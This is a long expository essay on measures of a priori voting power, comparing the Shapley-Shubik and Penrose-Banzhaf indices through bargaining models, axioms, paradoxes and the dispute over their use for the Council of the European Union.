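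This shows that the two ideas differ, but it is only a limited objection to φ. Members vote openly in many of the bodies that researchers study, including the Security Council. Even in a secret ballot, members can divide a budget if the proposal lists who gets what. Each beneficiary then has a reason to vote for it, so nobody needs to check how they voted.

P-power is also hard to apply to rules that let two separate groups both win. Under the fire-alarm rule, each of the six people is a winning coalition on their own, so each could claim the whole prize. The rule poses no problem for I-power, since it only means that anyone can set off the alarm. Game theorists call such rules improper and often exclude them, which Machover takes as a sign that they have P-power in mind.

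### Three voters under two rules

Suppose three members with one vote each can decide either by unanimity or by simple majority. Under unanimity, a member is decisive only when both others vote yes. Under simple majority, a member is decisive when the others disagree, which they do in two of the four ways they can vote.

| For each member | Unanimity | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Swings, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
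| ψ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| φ | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the three voters are dividing £3 million, φ is a sensible measure. Their positions are identical under either rule, so each can expect £1 million. If they are instead voting on whether to close a school, each can change the outcome twice as often under simple majority as under unanimity, but φ is the same under both rules.

The difference is greater in larger bodies. In Machover's example of seven members, any member's six colleagues can vote in 64 ways. The member is decisive in one of these under unanimity and in 20 under simple majority. The Shapley-Shubik index, φ, is 1/7 for each member under both rules.

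β fails this test too. For Machover the important difference is that β comes from an absolute measure, ψ, which passes it. P-power has no absolute version, because the size of the prize is not part of the voting rule. A member of the seven-person committee could gain more under unanimity than under majority rule, or less, depending entirely on what the committee had to divide.

A member may still prefer the rule with the lower ψ. Machover calls one such case "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome", after the British prime minister. Someone who expects to disagree with the other members will want unanimity, which lets them block any proposal. In the committee of three, Coleman's measure of a member's power to prevent action is 1 under unanimity and 1/2 under simple majority, while his measure of their power to initiate action is 1/7 under unanimity and 1/2 under simple majority.

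In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik set out to evaluate the "division of power", and the parts of a division always add up to the whole. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz defend this approach in *I-Power and P-Power*. They suggest that a committee's power comes from its authority to decide, which does not depend on its quota or on how its members' votes are distributed. If the members share a fixed amount of power, giving each of the three a third under both rules is correct.

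They admit that nobody really knows what the power of a committee is. If it means legal authority, it stays the same when the quota changes, but a member's influence is not a share of that authority. Each of the three members can change the outcome more often under simple majority than under unanimity, and none gains this influence at another's expense.

### Bargaining models that lead to φ

Some committees do divide prizes. Parties that form a government share out the ministries, and legislatures distribute money among regions. Coleman accepted one exception, a party convention that nominates a candidate, who can later reward the delegations that supported him.

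Members also bargain when they amend a proposal before voting, or support a colleague on one issue in return for help on another. Laruelle and Valenciano therefore distinguish "take-it-or-leave-it" committees, which can only accept or reject each proposal, from "bargaining" committees, which can adjust proposals in search of an agreement. They point out that many committees act sometimes as one and sometimes as the other. The Council of the European Union is hard to classify because governments negotiate over the text of a law before they vote on it.

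A defender of φ still needs to explain why bargaining would produce those shares. In 2000 Machover wrote that no convincing model of bargaining existed for more than two voters. He and Felsenthal even doubted whether P-power was a coherent idea. Laruelle and Valenciano have since done the most to provide such a bargaining model.

Laruelle and Valenciano started from John Nash's theory of bargaining. In Nash's basic case, two people can share something if they both agree, and otherwise get nothing. Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and showed that only one agreement meets them, the one that makes the product of the two people's gains as large as possible. In *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory*, Laruelle and Valenciano no longer required everyone to agree. They allowed any voting rule instead, so that any winning coalition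 under the rule can enforce an agreement.

Their solution again maximises a product of gains, but first raises each member's gain to an exponent that represents their bargaining power and depends on the voting rule. If the members are dividing a sum of money, each receives a share in proportion to their exponent. Suppose that A, B and C divide £6 million under [3; 2, 1, 1], and their exponents are their values of φ, which are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A receives £4 million, and B and C receive £1 million each. In this model, φ is both a measure of bargaining power and an expected payoff.

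In the model, members also need not end up as winners and losers. A and B could have shared the money without C, but all three reach an agreement that reflects what each winning coalition could have done.

Nash's conditions, adapted to committees, require only that a dummy gets nothing and that the members' names don't matter. Both φ and β meet these requirements, so the conditions alone don't determine the exponents. With β as the exponents, A would receive £3.6 million and the others £1.2 million each. Laruelle and Valenciano needed a further condition, on how bargaining power in different voting rules is related, to single out φ. They examined the conditions behind this result more closely in *Cooperative bargaining foundations of the Shapley-Shubik index* (2009).

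Another approach is to specify how members negotiate, including who can make an offer, who has to accept it, and what happens if someone refuses. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Noncooperative foundations of bargaining power in committees and the Shapley-Shubik index*, worked out how fully informed members would behave under a variety of such procedures. They found that φ is a limiting case of bargaining power, but so are other indices. The procedure that leads to φ is simple, which counts in favour of φ when nothing is known about how a committee negotiates.

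Other accounts of bargaining give quite different results. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], A needs only one partner, so B and C might compete to join A. If each kept offering to accept less than the other, A would end up with almost the whole £6 million. The index that John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed in 1978 gives A less. It assumes that only coalitions that need every member to win will form, that all of these are equally likely, and that their members split the prize equally. A would then form a coalition with either B or C and receive £3 million, while B and C would each receive £1.5 million on average.

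Felsenthal and Machover find Deegan and Packel's assumptions unconvincing, with good reason, since A is in a much stronger position than either partner and would hardly settle for half. The bargaining models give φ the basis in a theory of negotiation that Machover complained it lacked, but they don't make it the only reasonable estimate of what a member will get, even in a committee that exists to divide money.

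### Can φ measure influence?

Shapley and Shubik derived φ as an estimate of each voter's share of a prize, but others have derived the same formula without any prize. In Straffin's model, φ is a voter's chance of being decisive when all voters share the same unknown probability of voting yes. Machover accepts that this makes φ a measure of influence. The model contains no payoffs or bargaining, and it works equally well for secret ballots.

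He objects that φ is then no longer an a priori measure, because the model assumes that "the voters behave as clones, in a highly correlated way". "Clones" is an exaggeration, since two voters in Straffin's model agree only two-thirds of the time, but the objection doesn't depend on the word. Nothing in a voting rule indicates whether its members will judge proposals by a common standard, so the model uses information from outside the rule. A defender of φ can reply that ψ also needs an assumption about how opinions are related, namely that they are independent.

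Turnovec and colleagues defend φ as a measure of influence in another way. They rank the members by enthusiasm for a proposal and assume that if one member votes yes, everyone keener does too, and if one votes no, everyone less keen does too. The pivot's vote then always matches the outcome. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], suppose A is the keenest and C the least keen, so B is the pivot. If B votes yes, A does too, and their three votes are enough to pass the proposal. If B votes no, C does too, and A's two votes are not enough.

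B's apparently decisive influence depends on C. Suppose all three would vote yes and B alone changes sides. A and C still have three votes, so the proposal passes. B can defeat it only because, in this model, C is less enthusiastic and would also vote no. A member's φ therefore includes the effect of other members' votes changing along with the pivot's, which a swing does not. This is again an assumption about how opinions are related, and it may well be realistic for a committee whose members differ mainly in how much they like a proposal.

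Turnovec and colleagues also point out that game theorists can extend the Banzhaf index into a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, just as Shapley and Shubik turned the Shapley value into a measure of voting power. If a link with prizes disqualifies φ, it should disqualify β too. They conclude that the origin of φ is no reason to reject it, and that researchers need both measures.

They are right that a formula's history cannot settle what it measures, but Machover's position doesn't require that it can. He holds that a measure must begin with an idea of what voting power is, and that a model or a set of axioms must connect this idea to the formula. One could pay people according to β, but there is no reason to expect that bargaining would lead to those payments. There are such reasons for using φ to estimate shares. Straffin's model supports using φ to measure influence, but the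 model suits only some committees.

### One coalition, several swings

Laver and Barry thought that Banzhaf's method of counting was itself mistaken. Three winning coalitions are possible under [3; 2, 1, 1]:

| Winning coalition | Members who could bring it down | Swings counted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | 1 |
| A and B | A and B | 2 |
| A and C | A and C | 2 |

The coalition of A and B contributes two swings to the total of five, while the coalition of all three contributes only one. Laver, who favoured φ, objected to this because he thought members who could each destroy a coalition should split the profits.

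Barry added that the count in effect gives a coalition more weight the more members could bring it down. He thought that if coalitions have to be treated unequally, it would make more sense to give such coalitions less weight, because a coalition that several members could wreck is surely less likely to form.

Both objections treat a swing as a share of a prize. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the Banzhaf measure gives the probabilities of events that can happen together. When A and B vote yes and C votes no, the proposal would fail if either A or B changed sides, and B's ability to defeat it doesn't reduce A's. Similarly, if a safe opens only with two keys, each keyholder can keep it shut.

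Banzhaf's method also counts each coalition at most once for the same member. To find A's ψ, one counts each of the four ways B and C can vote once. B's ψ requires a separate count of the four ways A and C can vote. The unequal weights that Barry noticed appear only when the swings of all three members are added to get five, the total used to calculate β. His objection is therefore a good reason not to read β as each member's share of something, but it does not apply to ψ.

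Johnston's index came out of this dispute. Felsenthal and Machover report that Johnston, in his reply to Laver, pointed out in effect that he and Laver had different notions of power in mind, but was vague about it and then gave way. His index splits one point per coalition equally among the members who could bring it down. In the example, A gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points, and B and C get half a point each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These shares equal the values of φ here, though the two indices differ in general.

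The same confusion between chances and shares appeared in a 1999 debate about the European Union. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis were criticising the use of power indices to study the Council, which then had fifteen members. Four Mediterranean governments had β values of 11.2%, 9.2%, 5.9% and 5.9%, which add up to 32.2%, but if they had always voted as a bloc, the bloc's β would have been only 24.7%. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc if doing so reduced their power.

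Felsenthal and Machover point out that these figures concern influence, not shares of a fixed prize. If they were shares, the question would be a good one, because nobody would willingly join a group that received less than its members could get separately. The bloc's ψ would have been 35.5%, compared with about 11% for the largest of the four governments voting alone. Its β was lower than the members' combined total partly because forming the bloc would also have given other governments more influence, and the four had no obvious reason to mind that. But each of them would have had to consider how much say it would have in deciding the bloc's vote.

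## Axioms and paradoxes as tests of the two indices

People who disagree about what voting power is can still ask whether an index gives sensible results. Game theorists look for a short list of conditions, or axioms, that only one index meets, and for paradoxes, cases in which an index gives a result that seems absurd. Both methods rest on conditions that a supporter of the index may have no reason to accept, so each condition needs its own defence.

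### Three axioms in common and one that differs

Let P_i(v) be the power that a measure P gives to voter i under the voting rule v. Both φ and ψ meet these three conditions:

1. Dummy: P_i(v) = 0 if voter i never has a swing.
2. Symmetry: P_i(v) = P_j(v) if exchanging i and j leaves the rule unchanged. Only a voter's position in the rule matters.
3. Transfer: P_i(v or w) + P_i(v and w) = P_i(v) + P_i(w). Under "v or w", a proposal passes if it would pass under at least one of the two rules. Under "v and w", it has to pass under both.

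In *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, Einy and Haimanko restate the transfer axiom in a form that is easier to understand. If two voting rules gain the same new winning coalitions, each voter's power must change by the same amount in both.

For example, under [3; 2, 1, 1], A needs the support of B or C. If B and C also become a winning coalition, the rule becomes simple majority. Under [2; 1, 1, 0], A and B must agree and C is a dummy. If B and C become a winning coalition here too, B needs the support of A or C.

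| Change in power | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ, from either starting point | −1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| φ, from either starting point | −1/3 | +1/6 | +1/6 |
| β, from [3; 2, 1, 1] | −4/15 | +2/15 | +2/15 |
| β, from [2; 1, 1, 0] | −3/10 | +1/10 | +1/5 |

The new coalition gives B and C one swing each and takes one from A, who can no longer defeat a proposal that they both support. These changes are the same whatever other coalitions win, so ψ and φ meet the condition. β fails it because it divides by the total number of swings, which differs between the two cases.

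The fourth condition concerns the sum of all the voters' power:

φ_1 + ... + φ_n = 1

ψ_1 + ... + ψ_n = (the swings of all the voters added together) ÷ 2^(n−1)

This condition is enough to separate the two indices because the other three greatly restrict the possible measures. Einy and Haimanko show that any measure meeting those three must be a weighted count of swings, in which a swing's weight depends only on how many other voters vote yes.

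An example with three equal members shows how the fourth condition fixes the weights. With a quota of one, each member has one swing, when nobody else votes yes. With a quota of two, each has two swings, both with one other yes voter. With a quota of three, each has one swing, with two other yes voters. If the members' power must add up to 1, each has 1/3 under every quota, so the weights for swings with zero, one and two other yes voters are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, as in φ. If their power must add up to the total number of swings divided by four, each has 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 under quotas of one, two and three, so every swing has a weight of 1/4, as in ψ.

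Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that φ is the only index that meets its four conditions. Four years later, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, he and Shapley derived the Banzhaf measure from axioms too, but required the voters' values to add up to the total number of swings instead of 1. This is a rather weak argument for ψ, because that axiom already mentions swings, and it is hard to see why anyone would accept it without first agreeing that swings are what to count.

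### Why the 1953 proof was not enough

Shapley and Shubik claimed that every other scheme "leads to logical inconsistency", citing Shapley's 1953 proof in a footnote. Felsenthal and Machover explain why the proof does not support the claim. The proof covers all cooperative games, and one of its axioms requires that when games are added together, a player's value in the combined game equals the sum of their values in the separate games.

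The sum of two voting rules is never a voting rule, because a coalition that wins under both would get 1 + 1 = 2, while a voting rule allows only 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. The axiom about addition therefore never applies within this class, and the remaining axioms do not single out the Shapley–Shubik index φ. Kurz (2018) notes in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* that the normalized Banzhaf index β also gives dummies nothing, treats interchangeable voters equally and adds up to 1.

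Dubey closed the gap by replacing the addition axiom with the transfer axiom. Felsenthal and Machover accept his proof but call transfer "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power. Their doubt is reasonable if power means a share of a prize. A voter who already has several possible partners may gain little from one more, so the effect of a new winning coalition could well depend on which others exist. If power means influence and every swing counts equally, transfer follows.

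Even a valid uniqueness proof would show only that anyone who accepts all four conditions must accept φ. Someone who rejects the fixed total, as supporters of ψ do, can consistently use another measure.

### Attempts to do without the fixed total

Defenders of φ have therefore looked for a less demanding fourth condition. Einy and Haimanko propose gain-loss, which requires that if a change of rule gives one voter more power, at least one other voter loses some. It doesn't specify who loses or how much. The only index that satisfies gain-loss, the other three conditions, and the convention that a dictator has a power of 1 is again φ.

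Supporters of ψ will object to the gain-loss condition for the same reason as before. A move from unanimity to simple majority can raise every member's ψ at once, and gain-loss rules this out by assumption. The condition is weaker than a fixed total, but it expresses the same idea that members compete for a limited supply of power.

In 2025 Haimanko proposed a condition meant to appeal to people who care about influence. Suppose one member, chosen at random, becomes inactive, so proposals must pass without that member's vote. If nobody has a veto, a member's φ in the full body equals the average of their φ over all these reduced bodies. Haimanko regards this as a kind of robustness. The proof requires only a weak version, in which the equality holds for at least one suitable rule for each member of each possible group. Together with transfer and fixed values for dummies and dictators, that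 version singles out φ without assuming symmetry.

ψ fails the test even with three members and simple majority. If one of them is inactive, the other two must agree, and each has a ψ of 1/2. A given member therefore has 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the three reduced bodies, which average 1/3, while their ψ in the full body is 1/2. φ passes because it is 1/3 in the full body.

But the zero comes from the case where that member is inactive. In the two cases where the member can still vote, their ψ is 1/2, the same as in the full body. It isn't clear why a person's influence when present should equal an average that includes their absence, so this condition gives a supporter of ψ little reason to prefer the other index.

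### The bloc paradox

ψ has a simple property that φ lacks. If two voters merge into one who casts both votes, the merged voter's ψ is exactly the sum of the two original values. To see why, fix the votes of everyone else. If the pair cannot change the outcome even by switching together, neither of them is decisive. If the pair can change it, there are three possibilities:

- Both yes votes are necessary. Each of the two is decisive when the other votes yes, which happens half the time.
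- Either yes vote is enough. Each is decisive when the other votes no, again half the time.
- One particular voter's yes vote is necessary and sufficient. That voter is always decisive and the other never is.

In every case the two chances add up to 1, which is the merged voter's chance of being decisive. Averaging over all the ways the others can vote gives the result. In 1988 the game theorist Ehud Lehrer used a condition about merging in a set of axioms for the Banzhaf measure, so that the axioms need not mention the total number of swings.

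A voter who absorbs another's vote therefore never loses any ψ, but can lose β, as an example from Felsenthal and Machover shows. Under [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], A has 6 votes and B has 5. If A takes over the vote of one of the small members, the rule becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] and A's β falls.

| Member | Swings before, out of 64 | Swings after, out of 32 | ψ before | ψ after | β before | β after |
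|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 17 | 33/64 | 34/64 | 11/23 (47.8%) | 17/36 (47.2%) |
| B | 31 | 15 | 31/64 | 30/64 | 31/69 (44.9%) | 15/36 (41.7%) |
| Each remaining small member | 1 | 1 | 1/64 | 2/64 | 1/69 (1.4%) | 1/36 (2.8%) |

A's ψ rises by 1/64, which was the absorbed member's ψ. But A's β falls, because the merger also helps the other small members. Each of them is decisive only when A votes yes, B votes no and all the other small members vote yes. This is now twice as likely, because it requires three other small members to vote yes instead of four. The members' total power grows from 69/64 to 72/64, proportionally more than A's.

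When Felsenthal and Machover found such cases in 1995, they reasoned that nobody can lose power by gaining a vote, and concluded that β was not a reasonable index. φ showed none of the paradoxes they then considered genuine, and in this example it rises from 52.4% to 53.3%. By 1998 they had realised that they were treating β, which measures a share of power, as if it measured an amount. They still held that absorbing a vote cannot weaken a voter, but now applied this principle to ψ, which satisfies it.

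The same confusion affected an argument about quarrels. In 1975 Steven Brams noticed that two members who stopped cooperating could both gain power, as measured by φ or β, and concluded that members might have a reason to quarrel. Barry called this "manifestly absurd" and treated it as an objection to both indices. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh and the mathematician Adrian Vetta reply that a quarrel can hurt the two members and still increase their share of power if it hurts others more. In *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* (2022), they also argue that earlier definitions of a quarrel were faulty. They define a quarrel as something that makes the two members' votes less effective whenever they vote the same way, equally for yes and no votes. Under that definition, quarrelling never increases the two members' power as measured by φ or ψ.

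### The bicameral paradox

Felsenthal and Machover also changed their minds because of a paradox that affects φ. Many legislatures have two chambers, and a bill has to pass both. In *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker (1998) set the condition that if one member of an assembly has three times the power of another when the assembly decides alone, the ratio should stay three to one when the assembly becomes one of two chambers with no members in common.

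Suppose A, B and C decide by the rule [3; 2, 1, 1], and a one-member second chamber, D, gains a veto over their decisions. The combined rule is [8; 2, 1, 1, 5].

| | A alone with B and C | A with D added | B alone with A and C | B with D added | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3 before, 3 after |
| φ | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 4 before, 5 after |

ψ always keeps the ratio. A member of one chamber decides the fate of a bill when two things happen together: the member is decisive in their own chamber, and the other chamber passes the bill. If all divisions are equally likely, these events are independent, so the probabilities multiply. The second factor is the same for every member of the first chamber and cancels when we compare two of them. Here D votes yes half the time, which halves everyone's ψ.

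In Straffin's model of φ, by contrast, all the voters share an unknown probability of voting yes. D's approval is evidence that this probability is high, which makes it more likely that B and C both vote yes. When they do, A is decisive and B is not, so requiring D's approval reduces B's power proportionally more than A's.

φ can even reverse the order of two members. Suppose a law needs the support of at least nine of 17 deputies and at least one of three ministers. Then a president gains a veto.

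| | φ without president | φ with president | ψ without president | ψ with president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each deputy | 5.03% | 2.58% | 17.2% | 8.6% |
| Each minister | 4.82% | 2.76% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

According to φ, a deputy is more powerful than a minister before the president arrives, but less powerful afterwards. A deputy is decisive only if the other sixteen deputies split evenly. When everyone leans strongly towards yes, an even split is extremely unlikely, but two ministers may still vote no and leave the decision to the third. The president's veto gives more weight to proposals that most people like, so it favours the ministers.

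This seems to count against φ as a measure of influence, since the president treats all bills alike and treats deputies the same way as ministers. Someone who relies on Straffin's model can reply that the president's vote carries information about a bill's popularity, but nothing in the voting rule supports that reply.

If φ measures shares of a prize, its supporters can more easily reject the condition. A new member with a veto will demand part of the prize, and there is no obvious reason why everyone else should give up the same proportion. Felsenthal and Machover nevertheless regard a severe form of the paradox as a defect that might disqualify φ even as a measure of P-power. In 2004 they still thought φ was the best candidate available. *A Well-Behaved Index of a Priori P-Power for Simple N-Person Games* proposes a new index because all the earlier ones for P-power, as far as its author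 knew, violated at least one compelling condition.

### Contributing without being decisive

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a voter influences a decision only when they could have changed it alone. Abizadeh rejects that assumption. When three people all vote yes under simple majority, none of them is decisive, so a measure based on swings gives none of them credit for the outcome, although nobody else brought it about.

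The difficulty is worse when opinions follow a fixed pattern. Suppose 60 of 100 voters always vote together against the other 40, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Nobody is ever decisive, so any measure that counts only decisive votes would give all 100 voters zero power. Abizadeh's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* treats this as a question of political equality, because members of a permanent minority have votes of equal formal weight but less power, since there is "power in numbers".

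Abizadeh and Vetta designed an alternative in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021). For every division, it gives each voter a score between 0 and 1:

- A decisive voter scores 1.
- A voter on the losing side scores 0.
- For a voter on the winning side who is not decisive, consider every division in which one member of the winning side has switched but the outcome is the same. The voter's score is the average of their scores in those divisions.

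The measure is called recursive because the third step may have to be repeated. A voter's power is their average score over all 2^n divisions, if these are equally likely.

Suppose voter A is one of three members who decide by simple majority. When all three vote yes, any one of them could switch. If B or C switches, A becomes decisive and scores 1. If A switches, A is on the losing side and scores 0. The average is 2/3, and it is the same when everyone votes no. The other six divisions are two to one. A is in the majority and decisive in four of them, scoring 1 each time, and is outvoted in the other two, scoring 0. A's power is therefore (2/3 + 2/3 + 4) ÷ 8 = 2/3. If decisions require unanimity instead, the same method gives each member 5/12.

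| For each of three members | ψ | φ | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Unanimity | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

Like ψ, the measure gives members more power under simple majority, but the difference is 60% instead of 100%. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024) derive the measure from axioms in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, the journal version of their paper, and also interpret it as a probability. It is the chance that the voter becomes decisive at some point if members of the winning side in a randomly chosen division switch sides one at a time, at random.

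Whether this is a better measure depends on what "power" should mean. In a three-to-nil vote, each member helped to produce the result, and a theory of responsibility should probably recognise that. But a supporter of ψ can reply that power is the ability to change the result, which none of the three could have done alone. A score of 2/3 describes what would have been true if somebody else had voted differently. This reply is stronger for a priori power than for the permanent majority, where a count of decisive votes entirely misses a real difference between the 60 and the 40.

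Another approach applies the idea of making a difference to groups. In the three-to-nil vote, no single member could have changed the result, but any two could have done so together. Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, proposes a series of measures of how far a voter can join groups of various sizes that make a difference. Unlike the recursive measure, these give several figures for each voter, so they are less convenient for ranking voters.

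### Tests for voters with a veto

Abizadeh and Vetta have also proposed conditions concerning voters who can block a result alone, and they test all three measures against these conditions in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022). A blocker is usually someone with a veto, whose no vote defeats any proposal, but the definition also covers someone whose yes vote alone passes any proposal.

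| Condition | ψ | φ | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc that includes a blocker has no more power than its members had separately, added together | fails | fails | meets it |
| The same, but only for blocs made up entirely of blockers | fails | meets it | meets it |
| A blocker has at least 1/k of a dictator's power, if k voters can secure the result together | fails | meets it | meets it |
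| The same, but only if all k voters are blockers | fails | meets it | meets it |
| Adding a new blocker leaves the ratios between the others' power unchanged | meets it | fails | meets it |

The argument for the limit on a bloc's power is that members who merge lose the freedom to vote differently, and that each extra vote usually adds less than the last. φ fails the stricter version of this limit in the game [3; 2, 1, 1]. A has a veto, and A and B together can pass anything. Their φ values are 2/3 and 1/6, which add up to 5/6, but if they merge they become a dictator with a φ of 1.

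ψ passes that test, because two merging voters always have exactly the sum of their separate values. It fails when three voters merge under unanimity. Each had a ψ of 1/4, so their total was 3/4, and the bloc has 1.

This need not trouble a supporter of ψ. Someone who controls one of the three votes has a ψ of 1/4, which rises to 1/2 with two votes and 1 with all three. The last vote adds the most because it removes the only remaining obstacle. Abizadeh and Vetta recognise that returns can increase in this way, and they use this example to explain why imposing the limit on all blocs would be unreasonable. They think a blocker usually restores diminishing returns, but here all three members are blockers and returns still increase.

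The minimum for blockers raises a different issue. When ten members must decide unanimously, each has a veto, and together they can do whatever they like. Abizadeh and Vetta infer that each should have at least a tenth of a dictator's power. Each member's φ is exactly 1/10, but ψ is only 1/512.

The figure is low, even though the member can stop anything, because if the other nine vote at random, at least one of them will almost certainly vote no, and the tenth member's vote will make no difference. On Coleman's separate measures, the member has complete power to prevent action and hardly any to initiate it. The inference to a tenth also assumes that the members' separate powers must add up to at least the power they have together, which supporters of ψ deny.

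Abizadeh and Vetta reject an earlier version of this condition, from Felsenthal and Machover's 1998 book, that concerned a blocker's share of all voters' total power. They argue that the earlier version describes what an outsider would pay for the blocker's vote, and that φ's meeting it supports reading φ as an expected payoff. Their replacement compares the blocker with a dictator instead of referring to shares of a total, but its justification still relies on dividing a group's power among its members.

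The last condition is the bicameral condition applied to a second chamber with one member, and φ fails it in the example where D joined A, B and C. Felsenthal and Machover's original version compared the voters' total power before and after the new member joined. Abizadeh and Vetta changed this condition too, comparing only the voters' power when voting yes if the new member can veto proposals, and only their power when voting no if the new member can force proposals through. They reason that a veto makes yes votes less important relative to no votes, which may affect some voters more than others.

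This makes no difference for φ and ψ, because under both measures half of each voter's power comes from yes votes and half from no votes. It matters for the recursive measure, which would fail the original test. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], the recursive measure gives A 2.35 times as much power as B, and 2.58 times as much after D gains a veto.

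## The assumption that all ways of voting are equally likely

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, ψ, is a voter's chance of being decisive only if all divisions are equally likely. Nobody believes this of a real committee, where members agree with some colleagues far more often than with others and most proposals reach a vote because somebody expects them to pass. Supporters of ψ accept this, but defend the assumption as a way of judging voting rules, not as a description of how people vote.

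### Leaving out everything but the rule

Penrose assumed that the voters were indifferent, and Banzhaf called all combinations of votes equally possible. Coleman was more explicit about the limits of a similar assumption. In a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, he said it was appropriate for analysing "formal power as given by the constitution", but was no basis for predicting what a body will do when more is known about its members.

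To measure a priori power, all three had to set aside everything known about the members and the proposals. Felsenthal and Machover call this going behind a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. Behind the veil, there is no reason to think one division more likely than another, so all divisions get the same probability under the principle of insufficient reason. This principle goes back to a 1713 book by Jacob Bernoulli, though many writers credit it to Laplace.

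### Does ignorance justify equal probabilities?

Max Albert (2003), in *The Voting Power Approach*, rejected the last step. Not knowing which cases are more likely is no reason to think them equally likely, and the principle can give contradictory answers. Suppose you know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 2 metres. If all lengths are equally likely, the side has a 1/2 chance of being under 1 metre. But the area is between 0 and 4 square metres. If all areas are equally likely, the area has only a 1/4 chance of being under 1 square metre, which happens exactly when the side is under 1 metre.

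Albert saw the same problem in voting. One could assume that all possible numbers of yes votes are equally likely, rather than all divisions. Twenty voters can produce 21 totals, from 0 to 20, so a unanimous yes and a tie would each have a probability of 1/21. If all divisions are equally likely instead, the probability of a unanimous yes is one in 1,048,576, and that of a tie is about 18%. Albert thought the choice between the two assumptions was a matter of taste.

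Felsenthal and Machover (2003) replied in *The voting power approach* that the principle breaks down only when there are infinitely many cases, as with the square. They consider it safe for a finite number of clearly distinct cases that cannot be divided further, such as the 2^n divisions. A total of ten yes votes can be divided further, because it can come about in 184,756 ways. They argue that someone who knew nothing about the twenty voters would be irrational to offer the same odds on unanimity as on a tie.

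This deals with the square, but only partly with Albert's example. If all divisions are equally likely, the votes are independent, so even after nineteen of the twenty voters have said yes, the last has a 1/2 chance of doing so. If all totals are equally likely instead, the chance is 20/21. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would also not know whether they think alike, and after nineteen yes votes might well prefer the second answer. If divisions with the same total are also equally likely, Albert's alternative is Straffin's model with one shared, unknown probability of voting yes, and a voter's chance of being decisive is the Shapley–Shubik index, φ. Ignorance about the voters is therefore not enough to decide between ψ and φ.

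A better defence rests on the voting rule itself rather than on our ignorance of how members will vote. A voting rule is in effect a list of the 2^n possible divisions and their outcomes, and ψ counts every division once. Any other weighting adds a claim about the members. (φ counts every order of the voters once, but a voting rule contains no orders.) On this view ψ describes the rule whether or not anyone votes at random, but it does not measure how often a member will actually be decisive. Coleman had already accepted this limitation.

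Albert also complained that the theory predicts nothing, so political scientists could safely ignore it. Felsenthal and Machover answered with a prediction about the Treaty of Nice of 2001, which set a voting rule for a Council of the European Union with 27 members. Under this rule, a very small proportion of divisions would pass a proposal. They predicted that unless the Union lowered the quota considerably, the Council would tend to "get bogged down in immobilism". One could test this prediction, but it depends on the further assumption that a rule which would obstruct random voters will also obstruct governments that negotiate.

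### The dispute over the Council of the European Union

Besides their argument about the Mediterranean bloc, Garrett and Tsebelis objected more broadly to using power indices for the Council, partly because the indices ignore preferences. If governments have positions on a scale, those close together tend to vote together, so many of the divisions counted in ψ will hardly ever happen.

The assumption that all ways of voting are equally likely can matter a great deal, even with three equal members who decide by simple majority. Suppose the members stand on a line from left to right, and every proposal splits the line at some point, with the yes voters on one side. The left and right members can never outvote the centre, which leaves six of the eight divisions. If these six are equally likely, the centre member is decisive in four of them, a chance of 2/3, and each of the others in two, a chance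 of 1/3. ψ gives each member 1/2 because it treats all eight divisions as equally likely.

Garrett and Tsebelis also pointed out that the Council does not act alone. The European Commission drafts proposals, which then pass back and forth between the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament. Axel Moberg, whom Felsenthal and Machover describe as a practitioner, added that the Council has a "strong consensus culture". Governments keep amending a text until everyone, or at least a qualified majority, can accept it, so the final vote is often almost a formality. If all ways of voting were equally likely, 27 governments would all vote the same way only about once in 67 million votes.

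Felsenthal and Machover replied that the measure is for designing and assessing voting rules, which outlast particular alliances. This is a good answer to the objection that ψ misdescribes the present Council, because ψ was not meant to describe the Council as it is now.

Their replies on procedure are less complete. They point out that one can combine the rules of several bodies into one larger rule and count swings in that. Such a rule shows whose agreement is necessary, but it leaves out the Commission's advantage in drafting the proposal, since the Commission can choose the text it likes best from all those that would pass. Kovács and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Napel and Mika Widgrén that suggests this advantage may matter little for the governments' relative power. A model with strategic proposals gave results quite close to the standard indices, provided the Commission's preferences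 came from the same distribution as the governments'. That condition fails if the Commission usually wants more than most governments do.

Felsenthal and Machover describe the long negotiations that lead to consensus as a series of informal straw polls "in the shadow" of the formal rule. This is plausible, because a government that the others could outvote has less reason to expect concessions, but it doesn't follow that the concessions a government gets are proportional to its ψ.

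They also recommend ψ as the best available estimate of actual power over the long term, when nobody can know the issues or the alliances. This goes too far, because not knowing which governments will agree in twenty years is no reason to expect them to agree only as often as they would if each voted by coin toss.

### What enlargement would do to the Council

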